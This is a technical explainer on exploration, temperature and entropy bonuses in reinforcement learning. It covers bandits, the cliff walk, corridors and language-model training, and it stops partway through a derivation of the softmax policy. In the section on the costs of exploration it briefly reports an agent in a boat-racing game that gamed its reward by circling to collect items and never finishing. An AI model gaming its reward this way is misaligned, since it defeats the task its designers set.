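# Exploration, temperature and the cost of unconstrained early exploration in reinforcement learning

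## What exploration, temperature and entropy are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. It acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. It has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, so people usually add some randomness to its choices. They have to decide how much to add and at what stage of learning, and a poor choice can waste a lot of resources.

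### Agent, reward and policy

A woman who cycles across town to a new job every morning can illustrate the basic terms. She is the agent. The junction where she is waiting is the state, and the street she takes out of it is the action. Her reward, which she receives on arrival, is the number of minutes by which she beat the bus. Her policy is the rule that gives the probability of her taking each street at each junction; in modern systems, a neural network computes these probabilities. One complete ride from front door to office is a rollout, or an "episode" in older work. The action value, written Q, is the total future reward she can expect if she takes a given street at a given junction and then follows her policy.

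Suppose that three streets leave the first junction. The main road has an action value of 2, the canal path 1 and the market street 0. She does not know these values and can only estimate them from the rides she has made so far. An estimate based on one ride can be badly wrong. If she tried the canal path only once, on a day when a lock gate was shut, it may seem hopeless even if it is only a minute slower than the main road, or faster.

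Each morning the cyclist faces a conflict between exploitation and exploration. She can exploit by taking the street that looks best now, or explore by taking another to learn what it leads to. If she only exploits, she will never ride the canal path again and never correct her mistake about it. If she explores every morning, she will learn a lot about the streets but often be late. The value of a trial also depends on how many mornings remain. Testing the canal path might take her a minute longer once, but if it turns out to be a minute faster than the main road, she saves that minute on every later ride. The test is therefore a sensible gamble in her first week but pointless on her last day in the job.

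The same terms apply to a language model, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the policy is the model itself, and a rollout is one full response. The reward usually comes as a single number at the end, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

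### Temperature and the softmax rule

The simplest way to add chance is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks a completely random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. It treats a slightly inferior street and a terrible one exactly alike. The softmax rule is more discriminating, since it gives each action a probability that grows with its action value:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

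The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. τ is the temperature. Dividing by a small τ widens the gaps between the values, so the best action gets nearly all the probability. A large τ shrinks the gaps until the actions are almost equally likely.

The ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/τ), so it depends on the difference between their values, measured in units of τ. *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's online textbook at artint.info, gives the example that at a temperature of 1, an agent chooses an action worth two less than another about 14% as often. The effect of a given temperature therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. If the cyclist counted half-minutes instead of minutes, all her values would double, and τ = 1 would produce the behaviour that τ = 0.5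 produced before.

To describe how random a policy is with one number, researchers use its entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one action is certain and has a maximum of ln n when all n actions are equally likely. For three streets the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10. The table shows the cyclist's junction at three temperatures, assuming her estimates are correct.

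| Temperature τ | Main road (Q = 2) | Canal path (Q = 1) | Market street (Q = 0) | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 | 1.09 |

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is easier to picture. At τ = 0.5 the cyclist is choosing among about 1.6 streets, at τ = 1 among 2.3, and at τ = 5 among nearly three.

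A language model uses the same softmax rule, but applies it to the network's raw outputs for each token, known as logits, instead of action values. It also has far more options to choose from. Yang and colleagues report that Llama 3, Meta's open model family, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which puts the maximum entropy near 11.8 nats. Trained models have far lower entropy. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, at a temperature of 1.0, began with an entropy of around 0.4 nats per token, or roughly one and a half effective options.

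That figure is an average, but entropy is defined for a policy in one state and varies along a rollout. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures it for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answering multiple-choice questions and finds that it falls as the answer gets longer. Yang and colleagues add that entropy is higher at tokens used to plan the next move or shift between steps than at tokens used to carry out a step. The same temperature therefore has quite different effects at different points in a response.

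Neither epsilon-greedy nor softmax takes account of how often the agent has tried an action, as artint.info points out. A street with an average of 1 after fifty rides gets the same probability as a street with an average of 1 after a single ride, though the agent would learn much more from trying the second street again.

### How small chances add up

A probability of 0.016 looks negligible. It is the chance that the cyclist, at τ = 0.5, takes the market street on a given morning. But she chooses every morning. If an action has probability p at each step and the steps are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T steps is

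1 − (1 − p)^T

since (1 − p)^T is the chance of avoiding it every time. With p = 0.016 and T = 100 this comes to about 80%. At τ = 1, where p is 0.090, ten mornings are enough for a 61% chance, and at τ = 5 ten mornings give 96%. Real learning departs from the formula, because p changes as the estimates improve and one odd choice can lead to another, but the order of magnitude is usually what matters.

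A 0.016 chance per morning of riding down the market street matters little if the street is only slow, but it is a serious risk if the street has tram tracks that can throw a cyclist. Lowering the temperature reduces that risk. To bring the chance of riding down the market street even once in 100 mornings below 1%, she would need a temperature of about 0.22. At that setting, the chance of taking the canal path also drops to about 1% per morning, even though the path is harmless and she might well want to know more about it. At any given temperature, the probability of each action depends only on the estimated values, so lowering the temperature can't rule out the dangerous trial while keeping the informative one.

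It also depends on the estimates, which are least reliable at the beginning. A cyclist who has not yet ridden anywhere has the same estimate for all three streets, so at every temperature she chooses each with probability one third, including the one with tram tracks. A few unlucky rides can make things worse by reversing her estimates. If the market street seems to be worth 2 and the main road 0, she takes the market street on 87% of mornings at τ = 0.5. A low temperature makes her behaviour consistent, but whether that behaviour is safe depends on the estimates. Language models start in a better position because training on text has already shaped their scores before reinforcement learning begins.

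An agent that samples its actions is also less likely to succeed as the task gets longer. If a task needs the right action at every step and the agent picks it with probability 0.867 each time, it completes ten steps 24% of the time and a hundred steps less than once in a million attempts. Yang and colleagues name this as a central difficulty in training language models to reason, because the probability of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain. More randomness helps the agent find good steps but also makes it more likely to ruin a sequence that was going well.

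### Three dials that share a name

Papers and product manuals use the word "temperature" for settings that do different jobs.

The sampling temperature during training governs what the agent tries, and so what data it learns from. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that a language model's rollouts come from its own policy only when they are sampled at a temperature of 1. At any other temperature they come from a flattened or sharpened version of that policy, and the averages in the training formula are then taken over that version's behaviour. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports experiments at extreme training temperatures. At 4, behaviour stayed random throughout training and performance suffered. At 0.01, the policy became almost deterministic. Its single answers improved, but its repeated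 attempts at a problem became so similar that the chance of at least one being right fell.

The temperature used after training affects only the model's output, not what it learns, and whoever runs the model can change it between requests. The best value can differ from the one used in training. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, models trained at 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0 were all tested at 0.6, which had proved the better setting for answering. They scored 64.6%, 67.6% and 65.3% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Other sampling settings may also change after training. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) keeps temperature at 1.0 for both training and validation but lowers top-p from 0.95 to 0.7 for validation. Top-p restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up that share of the probability, so the validation answers are less random at the same temperature.

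Some companies now discourage or prevent users from changing the temperature. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results on hard mathematics. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sends. Neither policy has any bearing on how much a model explored during training.

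The entropy coefficient, α, is the weight of an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for staying random. Some papers also call α a temperature, because in the simplest one-step case the policy that maximises reward plus α times entropy is exactly the softmax rule with τ = α. But in a neural network that learns its policy directly, the two settings act in different places. Sampling at τ = 5 leaves the cyclist's scores at 2, 1 and 0 and flattens only the probabilities used to choose between them. An entropy bonus could push the scores themselves towards 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which give the same probabilities at a temperature of 1. This flattening would be part of the policy and would remain after training ended. Yang and colleagues write that α is hard to set because too small a weight fails to stop the policy from losing its randomness, and too large a weight adds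 randomness that serves no purpose.

### What exploration can cost

Exploration can do harm in four ways. First, it wastes data, because an agent that acts at random may take far too long to reach the parts of a problem that matter, according to artint.info. Second, it loses reward during learning. At τ = 1 the cyclist loses about 0.42 minutes a morning compared with always taking the main road, and her regret is the running total of such losses. Third, it can do irreversible damage. If the reward measures only minutes, the cyclist's exploration is unpenalised even when she knocks down a pedestrian on the market street. Fourth, it can start bad habits, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Yang and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

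## Random exploration in bandits and grid worlds, 1952 to 2002

Statisticians were studying how much reward a learner loses by experimenting decades before reinforcement learning became a field. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) described a player with two coins of unknown bias. The player makes n tosses, chooses a coin for each one, and gets a dollar for every head. Researchers now call this the bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. Each machine, or arm, pays out at its own unknown average rate, and the player chooses which arm to pull. There is only one state, so a pull changes what the player knows but not what the player can do next.

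### Two coins and the idea of regret

The crudest rule is to pick a coin at random and keep it whatever happens. If one coin always lands heads and the other never does, this loses 50 cents a toss on average. Robbins compared it with a rule that keeps the coin after a head and switches after a tail. This second rule does worst when one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads 58.6% of the time, where it loses 17.2 cents a toss. That loss never shrinks, because a single tail sends the player back to the useless coin, however many times it has already failed.

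Robbins then gave a rule that uses the whole record. The player normally tosses the coin with the higher average so far, but must toss coin A at certain times fixed in advance, and coin B at certain others. These forced tosses become rarer but never stop. For example, the player might have to toss coin A on tosses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and coin B on the toss after each of those. That makes 199 forced tosses in the first 10,000 and 1,999 in the first million. Robbins showed that under such a rule the average loss per toss goes to zero for any two coins.

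The total loss can still grow without limit. In the example, about half of the forced tosses go to the worse coin, so the player wastes roughly √n tosses out of n. Later work therefore tracks the total, which is the regret:

R(n) = Σ Δ_j · E[T_j(n)]

Here Δ_j is the gap between the average reward of the best arm and that of arm j, and E[T_j(n)] is the expected number of times the player pulls arm j in n pulls. In 1985 Robbins and Tze Leung Lai proved that, under mild assumptions, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n. If two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, their bound is about 17 pulls of the worse arm in 10,000, or a regret of about 8. The bound is exact only in the long run, so these figures are a rough guide to the lowest regret possible.

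### A schedule for ε

Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε does far worse than that, because its regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls. Suppose two arms have a gap of 0.5 and ε is 0.1. One pull in ten is random, and half of the random pulls land on the worse arm, so the agent wastes 5% of its pulls however much it has learned. Over 10,000 pulls, it wastes 500, at 0.5 each, for a regret of 250.

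The obvious remedy is to lower ε as the estimates improve, and Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, worked out how fast. On pull number n their rule sets

ε_n = min(1, cK/(d²n))

where K is the number of arms, c is a constant and d is a number no larger than the gap between the best arm and the next best. With two arms, d = 0.5 and c = 5, at the low end of what they recommend, the rule becomes min(1, 40/n). The first 40 pulls are completely random. After that the chance of a random pull is 40/n, and these chances add up very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of n. By pull 10,000 the agent has made about 260 random pulls. Half of them went to the worse arm and cost 0.5 each, which gives a regret of about 65.

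| Pulls so far | Regret with ε = 0.1 | Regret with ε_n = min(1, 40/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 65 |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 88 |

The schedule has the higher total regret until about pull 1,950. Nearly two thirds of its regret over 10,000 pulls comes from the first 1,000, so an agent that stops early incurs regret from exploration that it never gets to use. The table leaves out pulls on which the agent exploits with its two averages in the wrong order. Those are more common at first under the fixed ε, because the agent makes only about four random choices in the first 40 pulls.

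The rule's weakness is that it needs d, and someone who knows how far apart the arms are already knows a good deal about the answer. If the gap might be as small as 0.05, the same formula requires 4,000 purely random pulls before ε starts to fall. Auer and colleagues tested the schedule on seven bandits with two or ten arms, running each for 100,000 pulls and averaging over 100 runs. They set d to the true gap and searched for a good c on each bandit separately. With this tuning, the schedule nearly always beat the other methods. But no single c worked reasonably well on all seven bandits, and performance dropped quickly when c moved away from its best value. When c was too small, regret again grew in proportion to time, because the agent stopped exploring before it had found the best arm. The schedule also did badly on some bandits with many inferior arms, because it spreads its random pulls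 evenly over all the arms.

### Temperature, from physics to bandits

Softmax exploration seems to deal with that last problem, because it tries poor arms less often than promising ones. The formula comes from statistical physics. In a body at temperature T, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a physical constant. This is called the Boltzmann distribution, and many papers call softmax choice "Boltzmann exploration". Replacing energy with minus the action value, and kT with τ, gives the softmax rule. The rule also has roots in psychology. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) traces it to Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom about how people choose. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists Chris Watkins's 1989 work among the first uses in reinforcement learning.

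The practice of lowering the temperature also comes from physics. A metal settles into an orderly, low-energy structure if it cools slowly, but keeps its defects if it cools quickly. Simulated annealing, which Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 1983, applies this idea to problems such as finding a short delivery route. A program makes random changes to a route and accepts some that make it longer, but fewer as the temperature falls. *Adaptive Stochastic Resource Control* (2014) also recommends lowering the temperature τ in softmax exploration, at a logarithmic rate.

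The analogy is imperfect because a program annealing a delivery route can calculate the length of any route exactly, while a reinforcement learning agent has only estimates of its action values. The estimate for an action improves only when the agent takes that action. Cooling therefore deprives the agent of the information it would need to notice a mistake.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, set out two conditions that an exploration schedule should meet for the agent to end up with the best policy. The agent must take every action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting, and in the limit it must become greedy, always choosing the action that looks best. They called such schedules GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Setting ε, the chance of a random action, to c/n(s)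 meets both conditions, where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and c is between 0 and 1. This chance goes to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so random actions never stop for good. With 1/n² instead, the sum would stay below 1.65, and the agent might make its last random choice after a handful of visits.

For softmax they proposed a temperature of C(s)/ln n(s), where C(s) is the difference between the best and worst estimates in the state. This makes the worst-looking action 1/n(s) times as likely as the best-looking one. For the cyclist, whose streets differ by at most two minutes, the temperature would be 0.43 after 100 mornings and 0.22 after 10,000.

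Both conditions concern what happens after infinitely many visits, and neither indicates how long learning takes. The sum of 1/n over the first million visits is only about 14, so an agent using the ε rule makes, on average, at most about 14 random choices over those visits.

### Why cooling too early fails

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, asked whether softmax could also keep regret near the logarithmic minimum. They found that on some bandits, regret under the GLIE temperature rule grows almost in proportion to time. They also found that the temperature has to meet two conflicting requirements.

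The temperature τ must fall at least about as fast as Δ/ln t, where t is the number of the round and Δ is the gap between two arms' true averages. Otherwise, even an agent that knows those averages pulls worse arms too often. But if τ is below 1/(2 ln t) from the start, regret grows in proportion to time on some bandits. For any gap under 0.5, a temperature that meets the first requirement eventually falls below 1/(2 ln t).

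Their example has one arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a better arm that gives 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and 0 otherwise. Suppose Δ is 0.25 and the agent tries each arm once, then uses softmax with temperature τ = 0.25/ln t in round t. There is a 25% chance that the better arm gives 0 on its first trial. Its average is then 0 against 0.5, so softmax chooses it with probability 1/(1 + t²), which is 10% in round 3, 1% in round 10 and 0.01% in round 100. This probability falls so quickly that the agent has a 68% chance of never trying the arm again. So in about 17% of runs, the agent loses an average of 0.25 in every later round because of one unlucky pull. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds about 425 to the expected regret. The random pulls of plain epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would add 125.

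The agent gives up on the arm so easily because softmax doesn't account for how many pulls an average is based on. One remedy is to keep the temperature high for longer. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that regret grows only logarithmically if the agent holds τ at 1 for a first phase and then drops it sharply. They call this schedule nonmonotone, but its temperature never rises, so the failure comes from cooling too early rather than from cooling itself. The length of the first phase depends on the gap and the total number of rounds, which the agent rarely knows. The phase is also long. For two arms with a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the theorem's formula makes it about 3,200 rounds, during which the agent accumulates a regret of about 600.

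Their main repair gives each arm its own amount of noise. Softmax choice is equivalent to adding a random number to each arm's average and picking the largest total, if each random number is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, and multiplied by τ. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replace τ with C/√N, where N is the number of pulls of that arm and C is a constant. An arm with one pull gets ten times as much noise as an arm with a hundred. In the example above, the unlucky arm would keep its large noise until the agent tried it again, so its chance of selection would not fade away. The method's regret over T rounds is at most of the order of K(ln T)²/Δ, without requiring Δ or T to be known in advance. This bound exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of ln T. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) gets close to that rate by inserting phases of purely random choice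 between phases of ordinary softmax.

The practical importance of this is less clear. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* keeps τ fixed in its experiments, citing earlier tests in which lowering it over time brought no practical advantage. The 2017 result also covers only agents that apply softmax to average rewards. Modern policies, including language models, learn their scores by small gradient steps, and *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that an agent that learns this way does converge on the best arm.

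### Exploring where the estimates are weak

Since the 1990s, researchers have divided exploration into undirected and directed methods, a distinction that *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* credits to Sebastian Thrun. Undirected methods add randomness without regard to what the agent has already learned about an action. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) places epsilon-greedy and ordinary softmax in this group. Directed methods send the agent where it knows little. Thrun and Moller objected that random exploration wastes time in places the agent already knows well and can cause needless harm. They wrote that a child who learned this way would burn itself again and again simply because it was in its random phase.

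The best-known directed method for bandits is the upper confidence bound. UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues analysed, uses no randomness at all. It pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where n is the total number of pulls and n_j is the number for arm j. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After 1,000 pulls, an arm with 10 pulls gets a bonus of 1.18 and an arm with 990 gets 0.12. Pulling an arm shrinks its bonus, so the agent drops a bad arm after enough poor results. The logarithm makes the bonus of a neglected arm creep up, so the agent eventually goes back to it. The unlucky arm in the softmax example would be back in play within a few rounds.

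Auer and colleagues proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1, UCB1 has logarithmic regret without knowing the gap. With two arms, a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 pulls, their theorem guarantees a regret below about 150. This is an upper bound for every such bandit, so it does not show that UCB1 has higher regret than the tuned schedule's 65. In their experiments, a variant that also estimates how much each arm's rewards vary mostly came close to the tuned schedule without being tuned for each bandit, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

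Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, directs exploration but keeps it partly random. The agent maintains a probability distribution over each arm's true average reward. On every pull it draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and exploration declines without a schedule. The repaired softmax rule is similar because its noise also shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pulls.

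Directed methods save trials by not repeating uninformative ones, but they don't stop the agent from trying an action that is harmful the first time. UCB1 has to pull every arm once before it can calculate each arm's average, and its bonus is largest for the arms it has pulled least.

### The cliff walk

In a bandit, a bad choice wastes one pull. When actions also determine where the agent goes next, a random action can be much more harmful in some places than in others, and a good policy may have to account for that. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's cliff walk is the standard demonstration.

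The world is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. Weatherwax (2007) reproduces it in code in *LEARN_CW_Script*. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that moving onto a cliff square gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The rollout ends only when the agent reaches the goal. The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down again, for a total of −13. A route along the top row takes 17 moves and scores −17.

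Sutton and Barto trained two agents on this grid, both with ε fixed at 0.1. They differ only in how they update an action value after moving from one square to the next. Each nudges its old estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + max_b Q(s′, b)

SARSA: r + Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the new square, b stands for any move available there, and a′ is the move the agent actually makes next. (SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action.) The Q-learning target is calculated as if the agent will behave perfectly from the next square on, while the SARSA target uses the agent's actual next move, even if it is random. Researchers call SARSA on-policy because it estimates the value of the policy that chooses the moves, and Q-learning off-policy because it estimates the value of a different policy.

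Q-learning found the better route, which ran along the edge, while SARSA found a longer one through the upper part of the grid. During training, however, SARSA settled at a total reward of roughly −25 per rollout, and Q-learning at roughly −50.

The reason is the random moves. With ε = 0.1 and four directions, the agent takes any particular wrong step with probability 0.025. On the edge route, one of the four directions leads off the cliff at the starting square and at each of the ten squares above the cliff, so the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%. After a fall the agent starts again and may fall again, so there is about one fall for every three rollouts. This lowers Q-learning's average return by more than 30 points per rollout.

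None of these falls changes Q-learning's preferred route. The estimate for stepping off the cliff becomes very low, but the estimate for walking along the edge depends only on the best next move, which is safe. In SARSA's estimates, every step along the edge loses at least 2.5 extra points on average, because there is a 0.025 chance of losing 100 at the next square. Over ten squares that adds up to 25 points, while the detour loses only four. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that, with a fixed ε, SARSA converges to the action values of the epsilon-greedy policy, not to those of the best possible policy.

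Which agent is preferable depends on whether the score during training matters. If the falls happen in a simulator and only the finished policy matters, Q-learning is better, because its route scores four points more once the random moves stop. If each fall does real damage, the training score matters too. Over 500 rollouts Q-learning scores roughly 12,000 points less than SARSA, and at four points per rollout it would need about 3,000 further rollouts without exploration to make up the difference. Singh and colleagues argue for on-policy learning using the example of a robot in a dangerous environment, which has to keep exploring throughout its life and should therefore avoid places where a random action is likely to end badly. In their three-state example, the best action changes once half of the agent's moves are exploratory.

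If ε falls over time, both agents end up on the edge route, because SARSA becomes less likely to step off the edge at random. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) trained Q-learning agents on a similar grid with ε at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the score got worse as ε rose. With ε at 0, the agent made no random moves but still found the best route. This can happen when estimates start at zero and every move loses a point, because actions the agent has not tried then look better than those it has, so it explores without random moves.

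SARSA learns about the cliff only by falling off it. While all the estimates are equal, one move in four from the starting square goes over the edge, whichever learning method is used. SARSA's caution also depends entirely on the penalty for falling. If a fall brought −1 like any other move, the agent would lose only the time needed to walk back. The expected loss along the whole edge would then be about two points, and the four-move detour would not be worth taking. An agent cannot learn to avoid a harm that its reward leaves out, a problem that later research on irreversible damage addressed directly.

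### The corridor

Random exploration does harm near a danger in the cliff walk, but it can also fail to find any reward, as in a long corridor. The agent starts at one end of a row of squares and chooses between two actions on each square. One action moves it forward and the other ends the rollout, and which is which varies from square to square. The only reward is at the far end, after 20 correct choices in a row.

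An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. With ten more squares, it would succeed about once in a billion. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a corridor of this kind and compares it with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game known for how rarely random play earns points. Researchers also call such problems combination locks, because getting 19 of the 20 digits right is worth no more than getting none right.

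Tuning ε or τ does not help here. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains why for Q-learning with estimates that start at zero. Every reward is zero until the agent happens to complete the whole correct sequence, so no estimate changes before then. While the estimates are equal, softmax chooses uniformly at random at any temperature. Epsilon-greedy can be even worse, depending on how it breaks ties. Suppose it always breaks them in favor of the first action, and the second action is the right one on ten of the 20 squares. With ε = 0.1, it takes the second action only 5% of the time, and its chance of completing the sequence is about one in 17 trillion.

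*Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) cites a 1991 theorem by Steven Whitehead that generalises the result. For Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration, the number of observations needed to find the best policy grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal. In bandits, by contrast, simple epsilon-greedy is poor but still useful. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives its regret over T rounds as growing with T^(2/3), where √T is achievable. On a combination lock, each extra step doubles the number of rollouts the same method needs before it achieves anything.

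The difficulty of the corridor depends on both its length and what happens after a wrong choice. Random choice takes an average of 2.1 million moves to get through 20 squares when a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. It would take about 420 if a wrong choice moved the agent back one square, and 40 if it left the agent in place. This is why random exploration can work well in one task and fail completely in another that looks similar. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) looks for conditions under which purely random exploration followed by greedy behaviour learns a near-optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. It excludes combination locks, where greedy actions keep undoing the progress that exploration has made.

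Directed exploration solves the corridor. An agent that remembers which actions ended a rollout can walk to the furthest square it has reached and try an untried action there. Each failure rules out one action, so the agent needs at most 21 rollouts.

Researchers still use harder versions of the corridor as tests. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses two combination locks that give rewards of 0.25 and 1.0 at the end, and the correct action changes from step to step. An agent that opens the 0.25 lock first gets a reward to learn from, but a greedy agent will then keep returning to that lock and have few chances to open the other.

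## Entropy bonuses, 1991 to 2020

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of estimating action values first. Like the greedy agent with two combination locks, they often settle on a mediocre action before they have tried a better one enough times to learn its worth. The standard remedy, an entropy bonus, dates from 1991 and keeps the policy random for longer. Researchers disagree about why that helps, and the bonus encourages harmful actions as much as harmless ones.

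### Why policy-gradient learners settle early

A policy-gradient agent has a score for each action in each state, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the scores of actions that do better than the policy's average and lowers the rest. With a single state, the push on the score θ(a) of action a is

∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

Here J is the average reward that training tries to maximise, π(a) is the action's probability, r(a) is its reward and r̄ is the policy's current average reward. The difference r(a) − r̄ is the action's advantage. The formula includes the probability because the agent learns about an action only by taking it. An excellent action that the agent takes once in 1,000 attempts therefore gains very little per update. A fairly good action that the agent often takes gains a lot, which makes it more likely and so lets it gain even more.

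*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with 94% of its probability on the worst action. If the best action has 5% and the second-best 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If these two probabilities are swapped, the policy takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

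At the unfavourable start, the second-best action's score rises more than four times as fast as the best one's because the agent takes it more often. If the second-best action's probability reaches 99%, with 0.5% left for each of the others, the best action has an advantage of only about 0.10, because the average reward is close to 0.9. The push on the best action's score is then about 0.0005, some 80 times smaller than the 0.042 at the favourable start.

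These figures are for an agent that can calculate the gradient exactly. A real agent has to estimate it from samples, and with a 0.5% chance of choosing the best action, it would try that action about once in 200 attempts.

### Adding entropy to the objective

*Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Williams and Peng, 1991) tested several simple learning algorithms on optimisation problems. One variant, which also maximised the policy's entropy, did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure. The idea reached a much wider audience through A3C, an algorithm that trains on many copies of a game in parallel. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) added an entropy bonus to A3C and reported that the bonus improved exploration by discouraging the policy from becoming deterministic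 too soon. Researchers later tried the same bonus on language models.

For one state, the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π)

where α is the entropy coefficient. (Mnih and colleagues write it as β.) The push on each score now has two parts:

∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) · (r(a) − r̄) + α · π(a) · (−ln π(a) − H)

The first part is unchanged. The second is positive for actions with probability below e^(−H), which is one divided by the effective number of options, and negative for actions above that level. The bonus therefore shifts probability from more likely actions to less likely ones.

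The stuck policy described earlier, with 99% on the second-best action, has an entropy of 0.063 nats, so the bonus pushes up every action with a probability below about 94%. With α at 0.1, it adds 0.0026 to the push on the best action, which makes the total six times what reward alone would give. The worst action is equally rare, so it gets the same 0.0026. The push on it is still negative, but only a third as strong as it would be without the bonus.

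The entropy bonus is better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one, because its effect on an action's score also shrinks as the action's probability falls. Once that probability has fallen to 0.01%, the bonus adds less than 0.0001 to the score per update.

### Counting entropy at every future step

The term that Mnih and colleagues added concerns the policy's entropy in the state where the agent is now. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also counts the entropy of every state the agent will visit later. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, built on work by Brian Ziebart and others from the 2000s to apply this to neural networks. The objective is

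J(π) = Σ_t E[ r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)) ]

where E is the average over rollouts, r_t is the reward at step t and H(π(·|s_t)) is the policy's entropy in the state at that step.

The difference shows up when one choice leaves more options open than another. Suppose the cyclist's first junction has two streets. One leads to a junction with a single exit and the other to a junction with three exits, and all four routes to the office take the same time. If the bonus covers only the current junction, she has no reason to prefer either street and takes each half the time. If it also covers future junctions, the street leading to three exits earns an extra α ln 3, and she takes it 75% of the time. She then follows each of the four routes 25% of the time. Haarnoja and colleagues describe this as maximising the entropy of the whole rollout.

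The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). A neural network called the critic estimates action values with future entropy included, and a second network, the actor, moves its probabilities towards the softmax of those estimates. The algorithm can reuse old experience, so it needs less new data than A3C, and it learned difficult simulated tasks such as controlling a humanoid body with 21 action dimensions. Many later implementations adjust α automatically to keep the entropy near a target.

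### Why the best policy is a softmax

*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) gives a short proof without calculus that the best policy under an entropy bonus follows the softmax rule.

Start with one state and known action values Q(a). The definition of entropy turns the objective into a single sum:

J(π) = Σ π(a) · [Q(a) − α ln π(a)]

Now define a candidate policy π*, with Z as the number that makes its probabilities add up to one:

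π*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(b)/α)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = α ln π*(a) + α ln Z. Putting this into the objective gives

J(π) = α ln Z − α Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π*(a))

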